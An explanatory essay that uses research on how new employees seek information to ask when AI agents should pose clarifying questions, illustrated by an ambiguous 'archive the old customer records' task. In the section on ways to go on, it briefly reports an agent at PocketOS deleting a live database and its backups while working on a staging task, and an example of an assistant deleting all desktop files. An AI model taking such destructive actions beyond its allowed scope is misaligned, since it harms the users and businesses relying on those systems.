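# Newcomers asking questions at work as a model for when AI agents should ask

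## Why do new employees and AI agents both need to ask?

People who start a new job usually know their trade better than their new workplace. An accountant who changes firms can read a balance sheet on the first morning, but does not know which partner signs off a late filing or where last year's working papers are. Since the 1980s, psychologists and communication researchers have studied how newcomers (people in the first months of a job, who do not yet know how the organisation works) learn such things, and what keeps them from asking. AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks for a person, now face a similar problem. Their users' instructions often leave something out, and an agent can ask about it, search for the answer or carry on without it. Newcomers are therefore a possible model for when an agent should ask.

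Suppose a manager at a software company tells a new employee or an AI agent to "archive the old customer records". "Old" could mean accounts that customers have closed or accounts that nobody has logged into for a long time. Archiving by last login would include a customer who pays every January but hasn't logged in for two years, and would miss an account that was used daily until the customer closed it last Friday. Neither the employee nor the agent could tell from the wording which group the manager meant, and the manager may not have noticed that there was a choice.

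### What a newcomer does not know

Researchers call the first stretch of a job organisational entry, and the longer process that includes it organisational socialisation. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 256 studies, describes socialisation as the process through which newcomers pick up the skills and information that turn them from outsiders into insiders. At the start, newcomers are unsure about their tasks, what others expect of them, their colleagues and the organisation. Researchers often assume that this uncertainty is unpleasant, and that this drives people to look for information.

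Ability does not remove the uncertainty. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software companies, argues that no amount of technical skill makes up for missing organisational context. It bases this claim on Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity, which concerns how well a whole organisation takes in new knowledge, so applying it to a single newcomer is something of a stretch. But the claim is clearly right for the customer records, because someone who writes flawless database queries without knowing which accounts to archive can quickly archive the wrong ones.

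Experience can even mislead. *"What's It Supposed to Be?" … "Cooked"* (Harrison, 2014) sets out three features of entering a new workplace that the management scholar Meryl Louis described in 1980. Change is the difference in rank, role or working conditions between the old setting and the new one. Contrast is what a person notices against their own background, so two people making the same move notice different things. Surprise is the gap between what the newcomer expected and the actual job. Newcomers interpret surprises partly with assumptions from earlier employers, and some of those assumptions do not fit. If "old" always meant "closed" at the last firm, the new employee may not realize that it could mean something else here, and will be surprised only when the manager asks why the dormant accounts are still there.

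Employers try to fill the gap with training and handbooks. These help less than one might hope, because the organisation may tell newcomers too little or tell them irrelevant things, and newcomers may lack the background to interpret what they are told. This explanation comes from Miller and Jablin's *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry* (1991), one of the first models of how new hires look for information, as reported in Moring's *Newcomer information seeking*. Newcomers therefore have to find things out for themselves.

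What they look for falls into three broad kinds, which Harrison lists in her account of Miller and Jablin's model:

- **Referent information** is about how to do the job. Which records count as old? Where is the archive?
- **Appraisal information** is about how well one is doing it. Was the last batch right, and quick enough for the manager?
- **Relational information** is about where one stands with other people. Does the manager like working with the new employee, or find them a nuisance?

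Myers, Cranmer and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in information seeking among organizational peers*, divide information more finely, into seven types, and separate technical from referent information. People seek different kinds of information in different ways. Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. The accountants got technical information mainly by asking, and other kinds mainly by watching. One plausible reason is that a question about a filing procedure reveals much less about the asker than a question about whether they are good at their job.

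### What an agent does not know

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines one as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". In practice the AI system is a language model, and the tools give it access to files, web browsers, databases and the like. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a command, the surrounding software (the harness) runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next command, until the turn is complete. Each command can have real effects. Given the customer records, an agent might list the tables in the database, read a few rows, and then issue a command that moves several thousand accounts.

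The comparison with a new employee is already common. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to writing instructions for Claude, tells users to think of the model as "a brilliant but new employee who lacks context on your norms and workflows". It suggests showing the instruction to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. This advice is for the person giving the instruction, and it doesn't cover what the new employee should do when the instruction is poor anyway.

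It is normal for a task to be underspecified, meaning that its instructions leave out something needed to do it as the user wants. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that users may lack the time, or the knowledge of the field, to spell everything out. Often they do not know what they have left out until they see the result. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature. When a researcher reworded a request after reading the answer, they compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first lacked. The sample includes only reworded requests, so it cannot show how often requests in general are incomplete, but it does show people noticing their own omissions after reading an answer.

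*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the omissions into four kinds. LHAW tests agents by removing pieces of a complete instruction and recording what the agents then do. The table pairs one of the paper's examples of each kind with a gap of the same kind in the customer-records task.

| Gap | What the agent lacks | Example from Pu and colleagues | In the customer-records task |
|---|---|---|---|
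| Goal | What to produce, and what counts as finished | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? | A separate archive file, or a mark on each record where it stands? |
| Constraint | The rule, limit or method to apply | "List top customers." Top by revenue, or by count? | Old by which test, and since what date? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one, and where is it? | The sales database or the billing database? |
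| Context | Background that people in the organisation take for granted | "Send the report to the team." Which team, and by email or chat? | Do people on a free trial count as customers? |

Under this scheme, "old" leaves a constraint gap because the agent lacks a rule for which records to include. If everyone at the company has said "old" for "closed" for years, however, the rule exists and the agent just doesn't know the local jargon, so the gap is one of context. The type of gap affects where the agent can find the answer. Local jargon may be explained in a document, and any colleague can explain it, but only the manager can supply a cut-off date that the manager hasn't chosen yet.

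The four gaps are almost entirely about referent information. A goal gap can include the standard for judging the work, which is close to appraisal information, but nothing in the scheme corresponds to relational information. One reason is surely that an agent has little use for knowing whether its user likes it. Another is that Pu and colleagues derived the scheme from failures on 33 tasks in a simulated software company, by looking for missing facts that made agents fail or go different ways, and scoring the finished work would not reveal gaps in working relationships.

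Pu and colleagues call a request "underspecified" only if it lacks a critical fact. They exclude ambiguous requests, which have several readings that each lead to a complete answer. Huang and colleagues count both as underspecified. Their broader definition is more useful here because "old" is a borderline case, where the request includes the word but not the rule for what counts as old.

Some gaps in instructions don't require a question. Pu and colleagues run agents several times on each incomplete instruction and classify the gaps by the results. They call a gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the runs end in different states, and benign if the agent reliably works out what is missing and succeeds. Leaving ".xlsx" off the name of the only spreadsheet in a folder would presumably be benign.

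A clarifying question is one an agent asks its user about what the task requires, but agents also stop for other reasons. In Anthropic's study, the company's model classified why Claude Code, a programming agent, had stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13% of stops, asking for passwords or access for 12%, and seeking approval before an action for 11%. The largest group, 35%, consisted of stops to offer the user a choice between approaches. Some of those choices, such as "shall I archive by closing date or by last login?", may well serve the same purpose as a clarifying question.

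### Four ways to go on

The employee and the agent with the customer records have the same four options.

They can ask. One sentence to the manager is enough: closed accounts, or unused ones?

Both can look for the answer themselves. The employee can search the shared drive for a record-keeping policy or watch how a colleague does the same job. The agent can open the policy file or check what is already in the archive. If every record there belongs to a closed account, that is good evidence for the closed-account reading, though last year's manager may have wanted something different from what the current manager wants.

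A new employee or an AI agent can try something to learn from the reaction. For example, either might archive ten dormant accounts and wait to see whether an error appears or somebody complains. Such a trial should be small and easy to reverse.

Or they can guess, which means choosing the likelier reading and archiving everything that fits it.

Research on newcomers divides the options into seven tactics, while work on agents tends to use fewer. Huang and colleagues have the agent seek information, request clarification or proceed on an interpretation. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on the timing of questions, uses only two options, continuing under uncertainty or pausing to ask. Testing an action on a few cases is worth distinguishing from guessing and applying it to all of them, because ten archived accounts are easy to restore and ten thousand may not be.

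Guesses can go badly wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Ji and colleagues recount reports of a real case from 2026, in which an agent at the company PocketOS was working on a task meant for a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the live database along with backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it. Most wrong guesses do far less damage, often just wasting some work that one early question would have saved.

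Asking every time has drawbacks, which differ for employees and agents. Moring writes that a newcomer who asks directly risks appearing annoying and incompetent. This expected loss of standing is the face cost of a question. An agent has no embarrassment to avoid, but Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks for the user: the interruption, the delay while work waits for a reply, and a loss of trust in an agent that asks too much.

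A newcomer's question interrupts someone just as an agent's does, but the newcomer also risks embarrassment. That risk holds back pointless questions, along with some useful ones. An agent has no such restraint unless its developers build in a substitute. Still, the loss of trust that Pu and colleagues describe resembles a loss of standing, even if the agent does not suffer from it.

The comparison therefore needs testing, and whether it holds depends largely on why employees don't ask questions. If they mainly fear looking foolish, the research on them describes a problem that agents do not have. But if they are also judging whether the answer is worth a colleague's time, an agent has to make the same judgement, and decades of evidence on how people make it could be useful.

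## What ways do newcomers have of finding things out?

Newcomers who don't ask may still be finding things out in other ways. Miller and Jablin's 1991 model lists seven tactics. One is asking directly, and most of the others let a newcomer learn something without the person who knows it noticing. The model is theoretical. Miller and Jablin thought researchers had paid little attention to how new hires look for information, and they offered propositions for others to test.

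### What shapes the choice of tactic

Miller and Jablin name five factors that affect how newcomers look for information, which Harrison summarises. The first is uncertainty. The less newcomers understand about their new role, the more likely they are to look for information, and they look less as they settle in. They also search more deliberately than colleagues who are used to the workplace, because they notice how much they don't know.

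Social drawbacks have more to do with how newcomers search. Miller and Jablin assume that all communication has some drawback, so a newcomer weighs a tactic's possible drawbacks against its possible benefits. One such drawback is losing face by asking a question.

The source and the type of information also matter. The source can be a supervisor, a colleague, a client or the task itself, as when a newcomer learns from a database query that returns an error. The information can be referent, appraisal or relational. People's willingness to ask a particular source depends on the type of information they want. Most would happily ask a manager where the archive is, but few would ask the same manager whether hiring them was a mistake.

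The last factor covers differences between people and between workplaces. Some newcomers look for information mainly to stay out of trouble and others mainly to get ahead, a distinction that Moring takes from Morrison's later work. Workplaces differ in what they make available to newcomers, including whether there is anyone to copy. Harrison describes a contrast that the organisational scholar John Van Maanen drew in 1978 between "serial" socialisation, where experienced members teach the recruit, and "disjunctive" socialisation, where the recruit has no predecessor. Disjunctive socialisation leaves more room for new ideas, but Van Maanen thought it often left people confused or wrong about how the organisation worked.

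With the customer records from the previous section, the factors mostly favour a direct question. The manager knows the answer, or can decide it, and would learn little about the new employee from being asked which accounts count as "old". If the manager explained the rule yesterday and the employee has forgotten it, the employee is just as uncertain and the manager is just as good a source, but asking is socially riskier because it shows that the employee forgot. According to the model, less direct tactics then become attractive.

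### The seven tactics

Newcomers can ask an overt question directly to the person most likely to know the answer. In *How do new employees learn workplace norms and organizational culture?*, Pringle gives the example of asking a supervisor how to edit someone's paid-leave request in the company's software. Newcomers who ask this way tend to be comfortable with both the person and the subject.

An indirect question is a hint or remark made to the same person. The employee with the customer records might mention, where the manager can hear, that some of these people haven't logged in for years. If the manager says "oh, leave those", the employee has learned the rule without admitting they didn't know it. Harrison notes that this saves face on both sides. A manager who hasn't decided yet can let a remark pass more easily than a question.

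Using a third party means asking someone other than the primary source, such as a coordinator in another city, in Pringle's example. Newcomers do this when they can't reach the primary source, when the person or the subject seems unapproachable, or when they want to check something they have already heard. The tactic differs from an overt question in who gets asked, so the wording can still be blunt.

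Testing limits means learning a rule by breaking or nearly breaking it and watching how people react. Pringle suggests deliberately not logging an employee's leave request, but the employee would bear most of the harm.

A newcomer can also disguise the search for information as conversation. In another of Pringle's examples, a newcomer chats over lunch with a colleague, who thinks the conversation is about the colleague's coming holiday. The newcomer asks whether the colleague has sent in the holiday request yet, and then how far ahead people usually send one.

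Observing requires no conversation. The newcomer watches particular people do particular things, works out what seems normal and does the same. Moring points out that this depends on access to people who do the same job, and that a newcomer can misread what they do, especially with no chance to talk about it afterwards. For example, a colleague who skips an account while archiving may be following a rule or may have been interrupted by a phone call.

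In surveillance, the newcomer observes events and makes sense of them in retrospect by comparing them with past experience. Suppose the manager goes quiet whenever somebody mentions last year's clean-up of the database. Managers at the newcomer's previous firm went quiet in that way about projects that had lost data, so the newcomer concludes that this manager would welcome caution. That may be right, but the manager may also just find the subject dull.

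Observing and surveillance are both forms of monitoring, which means learning by watching people and events without asking. Pringle treats them as a single tactic, and in practice they must often be hard to tell apart.

The tactics differ in how openly the newcomer searches and how precise an answer they want. Openness and precision tend to go together, and the lunch example shows why. Moring notes that with the hidden tactics, the person who has the information may not know that anyone is looking for it. The colleague who says "oh, a couple of weeks" is making conversation, and might have checked the policy if the newcomer had asked outright. The colleague also can't correct a misunderstanding without knowing that the newcomer is relying on the answer.

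### What later studies found

Vernon Miller, one of the model's two originators, tested it in *An experimental study of newcomers’ information seeking behaviors during organizational entry* (1996). Miller thought earlier research on newcomers had defined information seeking too narrowly. The experiment found five distinct tactics: overt questions, indirect questions, third parties, observing and testing. Disguised conversations and surveillance are not among them. Perhaps they are too similar to other tactics to be distinguished, since a disguised conversation is much like a series of indirect questions.

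Newcomers in the experiment varied their tactics with the type of information, its source, the social risks of seeking it and the department they were assigned to. These match four of the five factors in the 1991 model, counting the department as a contextual difference. The experiment therefore supports the central idea that people choose between tactics partly by the social risks of each.

Morrison followed real newcomers, the 205 accountants who mostly asked about technical matters and watched to find out the rest. They went mainly to supervisors for technical information, the demands of their role and feedback on their performance, but relied mostly on peers for norms and social information. They must therefore have learned a good deal about the firm by watching how their peers behaved.

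These patterns held steady over the first six months. This is consistent with Miller and Jablin's expectation that newcomers would search less as their uncertainty fell, because a pattern can stay the same while the amount of searching shrinks. For example, an accountant may ask half as many questions in month six and still put the technical ones to the supervisor.

Morrison also found that information seeking was related to how satisfied the accountants were, how well they performed and whether they intended to leave. Moring reports that a second Morrison article from the same year associated active seeking with a stronger orientation towards learning. Asking and watching probably make people better at their jobs to some extent, but the relationship could partly run the other way, because an accountant who is doing well and likes the firm may find it easier to approach a supervisor.

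*Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007) pooled earlier studies, covering 70 separate samples of newcomers, in a meta-analysis that tested how information seeking might help them. In its model, information seeking and the employer's own efforts to help newcomers settle in make them clearer about their role, more confident that they can do it (self-efficacy) and better accepted by their colleagues. These changes in turn affect satisfaction, commitment, performance and whether people stay. The results generally supported the model.

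There is less agreement on how many tactics exist. Sturgis (1997), in *An Exploration of the Information Exchange Process*, used qualitative methods and identified 17 strategies, where earlier frameworks had two, three, five or seven. More recent work uses fewer categories. *Information‐seeking behaviour*, for instance, uses two, explicit and implicit seeking, and describes the role of information seeking in socialisation as still ambiguous after more than three decades of studies. The number depends on how finely a researcher divides the behaviour, so these counts don't necessarily conflict. Seven categories are convenient for a comparison with agents, because two would hide the difference between reading a log and hinting to a manager.

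Sturgis also found 34 strategies that people in the organisation use to pass information to newcomers, in words and otherwise. Newcomers therefore learn from many cues that other people supply, as well as from their own searching.

The quiet tactics are also hard to study. Harrison looked for Miller and Jablin's tactics in 16 episodes of *Hell's Kitchen*, a television contest in which aspiring chefs compete for a job. The contestants' choice of tactic was related to whom they were seeking information from, though people competing on television are a doubtful guide to an ordinary office. Harrison had to leave out observing and surveillance because they happen in the newcomer's head and produce no speech to classify. Any study that works from recorded talk will also miss them, and will make newcomers look more dependent on questions than they are.

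### The same tactics in an AI agent

The table pairs each tactic with the closest thing an AI agent could do, again using the customer records task. Some pairings are much looser than others.

| Tactic | What the new employee does | Nearest agent behaviour | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt question | Asks the manager which accounts count as old | Stops and asks the user | Closely |
| Indirect question | Remarks that some customers haven't logged in for years | States an assumption and invites correction | Only on the surface, because the agent's uncertainty is in plain view |
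| Third party | Asks a colleague what the manager usually wants | Asks another agent, or another person at the company | Well, if the other party knows something more |
| Testing limits | Archives a few accounts and waits for complaints | Tries the command on a few records or on a copy | Partly; a later section takes this up |
| Disguising conversations | Steers lunchtime talk towards last year's clean-up | Slips the question into small talk with the user | Badly, and developers should avoid it |
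| Observing | Watches a colleague archive accounts | Reads past tickets (written requests for work) and system logs | Well for actions, poorly for reasons |
| Surveillance | Interprets the manager's silence in the light of an earlier job | Compares the request with notes from earlier sessions | Loosely, and only if the agent has such notes |

Stating an assumption resembles asking an indirect question because neither requires an answer. An agent might write, "I'm treating 'old' as 'closed'; tell me if that's wrong", and the user can ignore it. However, the newcomer's indirect question hides a gap in knowledge, while the agent's statement shows the user the gap. The statement only helps if the user reads it in time. If it appears only in a final summary, after the agent has moved ten thousand records, the user can still object but the work is already done.

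Newcomers use third parties partly to confirm what they have heard, which works because a colleague has separate experience of the manager. A second agent that runs on the same model and reads the same files has no such experience, so it may well make the same wrong guess as the first. Their agreement would then look like confirmation.

An agent's clearest advantage over a newcomer is in observing, because it can read several years of tickets in a few minutes, while a newcomer watches one colleague at a time. But the agent can still misread what it finds. For example, it may see in a log that someone archived every account with no login for twelve months. The log may not record that this was a one-off request from an auditor, whereas a newcomer at the next desk could have asked why the accounts were being archived.

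Tickets and logs also leave out most of what Morrison's accountants learned from their peers. Suppose the sales team gets upset whenever an account disappears shortly before the end of a quarter, and nobody has written this down. A new employee will probably hear about it within a few weeks by being in the office. An agent that sees only files and its user's messages won't, because it gets few of the unprompted cues that Sturgis counted. So an agent may need to ask about unwritten norms that a newcomer could pick up by watching, unless somebody has already told it about them.

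Surveillance transfers to agents even less well, because it draws on the newcomer's own past. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can compare today's request with last month's. Without notes, it must rely on its training, which covers many other organisations but perhaps not this one. Assumptions from that training can mislead it, just as assumptions from previous employers can mislead an experienced newcomer.

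The comparison between newcomers and agents is weakest for indirect and disguised questions. People use them to save face, which an agent doesn't need to do, so it would give up the precision of a direct question and gain nothing. The user would lose more, because someone who doesn't realise that an agent is unsure can't correct it and has no reason to check that part of the work with particular care. Worse, the user may take an agent's casual remark as small talk and give a casual reply, which the agent then treats as an instruction. Stating an assumption doesn't hide the agent's uncertainty, and it takes the user no more effort than a disguised question. Even if a disguised question feels less like an interruption, the user still has to read it and reply.

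An agent does have reason to copy one part of face-saving. Indirect questions also protect the person being asked from embarrassment, which a user can feel even if an agent can't. Saying "Your instruction is unclear" blames the manager. Asking "Should I archive closed accounts, or unused ones?" gets the same information without assigning blame. The agent can word the question tactfully without hiding that it is asking one.

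The evidence that information seeking helps newcomers also applies less strongly to agents. In the 2007 meta-analysis, part of the benefit came through confidence and acceptance by colleagues. An agent that asks which accounts to archive gets a clearer task, which is the counterpart of role clarity, but it doesn't gain confidence or acceptance by asking.

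## What makes employees ask or stay quiet?

New employees often keep useful questions to themselves. In 1983, Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings proposed an explanation that has guided most research on the subject since. They were writing about feedback seeking, which means deliberately trying to find out whether one's work is right and good enough. In their account, people weigh the expected benefits of feedback against the expected drawbacks, and seek it if the benefits seem greater.

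### The cost-value model

Feedback is valuable mainly because it helps someone do the job better. A new employee who learns that the first batch of archived customer records was wrong can get the second batch right. But asking for feedback takes effort (finding the manager, waiting for a reply), and the employee risks looking bad or misreading the answer.

These costs depend on the tactic. Direct questions have the higher face cost, and monitoring has the higher risk of misreading.

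Anseel, Beatty and colleagues (2015), in *How are we doing after 30 years?*, point out that newcomers have much to gain from feedback but also want to make a good impression. So the model alone can't predict whether newcomers will ask more than established employees. Researchers have to measure how much each consideration matters.

In *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, Ashford and Northcraft (1992) used an experiment to isolate how concern about looking bad affects asking. They had 67 students play a manager and answer ten office memos on a computer. After each answer, a student could request feedback, a paragraph on the merits of the possible responses. Some students worked alone in a cubicle. Others had two observers sitting about ten feet away, with a large screen that showed the observers everything on the student's monitor, including requests for feedback but not its contents.

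Students working alone requested feedback after 6.5 of the ten memos on average. This fell to 4.8 with observers who were supposedly not judging them, and to 3.8 with observers who were there to evaluate them. The feedback was equally useful in all three conditions and took almost no effort to get, so the difference must come mainly from being seen to ask. Students who were watched also said they were more nervous about asking, and this nervousness accounted for much of the drop. They were no more anxious about the task itself, so they probably weren't just hurrying to get away from the observers.

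Ashford and Northcraft also told some students how often other people asked. Those told that a typical participant asked after nearly every memo averaged 6.5 requests, and those told about once averaged 2.7. But even students who believed that nearly everyone asked made fewer requests in front of evaluators (5.5) than alone (7.9). Knowing that questions are normal seems to encourage people without removing the embarrassment. However, the experiment had only 67 students across nine conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest reduction in embarrassment.

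### What surveys of employees show

Anseel and colleagues ran a meta-analysis of 69 articles to see whether the model holds in real jobs. They included only studies of actual feedback seeking, in workplaces or close simulations of them, and left out studies of what people said they would do, because people often don't act on such intentions.

The table gives Anseel and colleagues' main results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. They corrected the correlations for measurement error, since an imprecise questionnaire makes a relationship look weaker than it is. They also calculated credibility intervals, which estimate how much the true correlation varies across settings. If the interval includes zero, the relationship may be absent or reversed in some workplaces.

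| What goes with feedback seeking | Corrected correlation | Studies | Interval crosses zero? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived value | 0.44 | 8 | No | People who find feedback useful seek clearly more of it |
| Perceived cost, all seeking | −0.17 | 10 | Yes | People who find it costly seek slightly less, but not everywhere |
| Perceived cost, direct asking | −0.25 | 8 | No | People who find it costly ask less |
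| Perceived cost, monitoring | −0.01 | 7 | Yes | Cost makes no difference to watching |
| Uncertainty | −0.12 | 3 | Yes | Unsure people seek slightly less, if anything |
| Role ambiguity | 0.00 | 9 | Yes | Not knowing what the job requires makes no overall difference |
| Time in the organisation | −0.19 | 11 | No | Long-serving employees seek somewhat less |
| Job performance | 0.07 | 11 | Yes | People who seek feedback perform barely better |

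Value has the strongest relationship here, but a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the variation between people unexplained. Cost has a weak relationship when the two tactics are combined. When they are separated, higher cost goes with less direct asking, as the model predicts, but is unrelated to monitoring.

Employees who are afraid to ask don't seem to watch more closely instead. If they did, monitoring would rise with the perceived downsides of asking, but the correlation between the two is zero. Employees who ask a lot also tend to monitor a lot (a correlation of 0.52). An employee who finds asking too embarrassing therefore probably gets less feedback.

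In some individual studies, perceived cost does not predict how much feedback employees seek. *An Integrated Model of Feedback Seeking Behavior* (VandeWalle, Ganesan and colleagues, 1999) found this in a survey of 310 salespeople, although perceived value did predict feedback seeking. This fits the wide credibility interval for cost. A later meta-analysis, *A reinforcement sensitivity theory view of seeking behaviors at work* (Sherf, Croitoru and McElroy, 2024), covers advice, help and information as well as feedback. Reinforcement sensitivity theory separates responses to reward from responses to threat, which is close to the distinction between value and cost.

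Employees who had a good relationship with their supervisor asked for feedback much more (0.43), though only three studies measured this. Anseel and colleagues suggest that these supervisors are less likely to react badly and more likely to give a helpful answer, which would make asking less risky and more useful.

Employees seek less feedback the longer they have been in an organisation. They may need less of it, or they may find asking more embarrassing because colleagues expect them to know their job by now. Asking and monitoring fall at about the same rate (−0.19 for asking, −0.21 for monitoring). If embarrassment were the main reason, asking should fall faster, since monitoring is discreet. This suggests that the main reason is less need, although few studies measured the two tactics separately.

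### Why doesn't uncertainty lead to more questions?

The results for uncertainty surprised researchers. In 1995, Morrison had called reducing uncertainty "the dominant motive" for seeking feedback. If this were the only motive, both uncertainty and role ambiguity should have clearly positive correlations with feedback seeking.

Anseel and colleagues think the timing of the surveys may explain why uncertainty appears to go with silence. Suppose two new employees start on Monday, equally unsure whether they are archiving records properly. One asks the manager on Tuesday and gets a clear answer. The other says nothing. If both fill out a questionnaire on Friday, the one who asked will report feeling certain and the one who stayed quiet will report feeling unsure, even though uncertainty prompted the question. To separate the effect of uncertainty on asking from the effect of asking on uncertainty,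 researchers need to follow people over time, and Anseel and colleagues found very few such studies in their meta-analysis.

Managers could also produce this pattern. An approachable manager is easier to ask and probably explains the job better, so their staff would both ask more questions and be more certain about their work.

The correlation for role ambiguity is zero overall, but results vary so much between studies that the true correlation could be around 0.3 in some workplaces and −0.3 in others. The figure for general uncertainty comes from only three studies, with 651 people in total. So the surveys show that uncertainty doesn't reliably lead people to ask questions, but not that it discourages them from asking.

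The link with job performance is also weaker than researchers had assumed, but the estimate depends a lot on how the studies collected their data. Zhang, Qin and Liu (2020), in *Does seek feedback improve performance?*, pooled 62 studies with 15,141 people and found a correlation of 0.33, far above the 0.07 that Anseel and colleagues found. The correlation was 0.43 in studies that measured everything at one time and from one source. People who think well of themselves may well report that they seek feedback and that they do good work, which would inflate that figure. The correlation was 0.15 in studies that followed people over time with matched data. That is probably the best of these estimates, and it is fairly close to 0.07. Both meta-analyses found that asking was more closely related to performance than monitoring was.

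All these studies are also limited as a comparison for AI agents, because Anseel and colleagues included information seeking only where it concerned the person's own performance. Feedback seeking therefore includes "Was my last batch all right?" but not "Which accounts count as old?" Morrison's accountants mostly asked about such technical matters openly, so employees probably lose less face by asking a clarifying question than these results imply.

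### When asking causes no embarrassment

If people stay quiet to avoid losing face, they should ask more questions when that risk is removed. Two early experiments tested this with computers. *Person- versus computer-mediated feedback* (Kluger and Adler, 1993) found that people were more likely to seek feedback from a computer than from another person. *The Effects of Information Technology and the Perceived Mood* (1993) compared feedback given face to face, by a person through a computer, and by the computer itself. People sought feedback more often in both computer conditions than face to face. Since a person still gave the feedback in one of those conditions, some of the reluctance must come from asking in person, not just from another person knowing they asked.

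However, in a 1991 experiment with the same three channels, Ang, Straub and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much feedback people requested and how well they did the task.

Most office workers can now ask a chatbot instead of a person, and many new hires do. Northern Kentucky University's *From Day One to Day 90* reports a survey of 1,000 Americans who had started a job within the past year. When they got stuck, 44% turned to AI first, 25% to a colleague and 20% to their manager. Even among those who worked entirely on site, 41% tried AI first. A survey company ran the survey for the university, which calls it non-scientific and advertises its online business degree on the same page. The exact percentages don't deserve much weight, but turning to AI first is evidently common.

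It is less clear that embarrassment explains why employees prefer to ask AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a 2026 survey of 1,068 Australian employees by ELMO Software, which sells personnel software. The main reasons employees gave for preferring AI were speed (57%), convenience (44%) and better answers (44%). In the cost-value model, the first two reduce effort and the third adds value. A chatbot reduces both effort and the risk of embarrassment, so counting questions can't show which reduction matters more. Employees may also be more willing to tell a survey that they were in a hurry than that they were embarrassed.

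Better evidence for the role of face comes from the University of Amsterdam. Zhao's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a survey, run in several waves with three co-authors, of more than 400 newcomers who were all less than six months into their jobs. Newcomers who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to seek help from AI. Those who mainly wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to go to colleagues. Speed alone wouldn't explain this split, because a chatbot answers both groups equally fast. Zhao doesn't give the size of these effects, so fear of losing face may still be a minor reason for most people.

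The split also helps explain a puzzling result in the meta-analysis. Anseel and colleagues found that people who care about demonstrating their competence seek more feedback (0.20), although one might expect them to avoid exposing their gaps. Anseel and colleagues suspected that the result came from people who want to prove themselves, but had too few studies to check. Zhao's findings on newcomers are consistent with that explanation. Some people see a question as a chance to look keen, and the next section examines whether colleagues see it that way.

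In Microsoft's study *New employee Copilot usage*, Vorvoreanu, Graham and colleagues (2025) collected surveys, interviews and diaries from 125 of the company's interns who used its AI assistant, Copilot. The interns valued it partly as a "nonjudgmental assistant" while they adapted to the workplace. Those who used it more often felt better socialised and identified more strongly with their teams. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that chatbots isolate new employees, but it is only a correlation, and Microsoft has an interest in the result. Getting on well with their teams may have led interns to use Copilot more, since some learned to use it from peers.

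### What a colleague adds to an answer

In Zhao's study, help from AI let newcomers finish their work faster, while help from colleagues strengthened their social ties and sense of belonging. Axios' *What chatbot mentors can't give you* (2025) adds that less experienced workers need practice in asking the right question at the right time, and that a chatbot that will answer anything at any hour gives them little of that practice.

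A colleague also knows the organisation. HRD's *New hires turn to AI over managers and HR during onboarding* reports that 55% of new hires in the Northern Kentucky survey used AI to summarise long documents, but only 20% used it to decode company acronyms or jargon. A general chatbot that lacks the local meaning of "old" may still answer confidently based on the usual one. The employee could then archive the wrong accounts without feeling any need to ask.

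The person being asked also learns from the question. A manager who hears the same question from three new employees may realise that the instruction was unclear. If all three ask a chatbot instead, the manager finds out only when errors turn up in the records.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using AI for a task makes people less inclined to involve colleagues afterwards. In the study, 248 knowledge workers read short descriptions of office situations, some with AI and some without, and said whether they would seek a colleague's feedback. They were less inclined to do so in the situations with AI, especially when it was used for brainstorming. Whether the AI could draw on company documents made no clear difference.

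Workers were more inclined to approach a colleague when their exchange with the AI was visible in a shared workspace than when it was private. This is surprising if people hold back questions to save face, because a shared workspace exposes their uncertainty to more people. Perhaps once colleagues have seen the question, asking them about it reveals little more. Workers were reporting their intentions in imagined situations, a kind of evidence that Anseel and colleagues excluded, so the effect on actual behavior could be smaller.

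### What this means for AI agents

People don't reliably ask more questions when they are more uncertain, even though they may find uncertainty unpleasant. They ask when the answer seems useful enough to justify the trouble. An AI agent has no face to lose, but we shouldn't expect uncertainty alone to make it ask either. When it can read an instruction in two ways, it needs some way to decide whether to ask. That means comparing what the answer would change with how much the question would burden the user. A later section gives a formal rule for this comparison.

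Telling an agent that users dislike interruptions makes asking seem less worthwhile, so the agent will probably ask less. It may not make up for this by reading more files. Employees who saw more downside to asking did not, on average, monitor any more than others. An agent might differ, since its developers can instruct it to search before asking. They should measure whether it does, because an agent that asks less without searching more is guessing more often.

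Developers could also tell an agent how often to ask, much as Ashford and Northcraft told students what was typical. That changed the students' behaviour a great deal, but a target number of questions doesn't help an agent choose the right ones. An agent that aims for one question per task could ask what to name the archive folder and then guess which customers to put there.

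## Do people who ask look less competent?

The students in Ashford and Northcraft's experiment asked for less feedback when someone was watching, as though asking would count against them. Keeping quiet can be sensible if colleagues do think less of people who ask, but otherwise newcomers give up useful answers for no reason. In most experiments on this question, people who asked for advice lost little or no standing, and in some they gained standing, though there were penalties too, most clearly for leaders.

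### Does asking for advice make a good impression?

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer, 2015), which concluded that people hold back from asking because they fear looking incompetent, and that the fear is misplaced.

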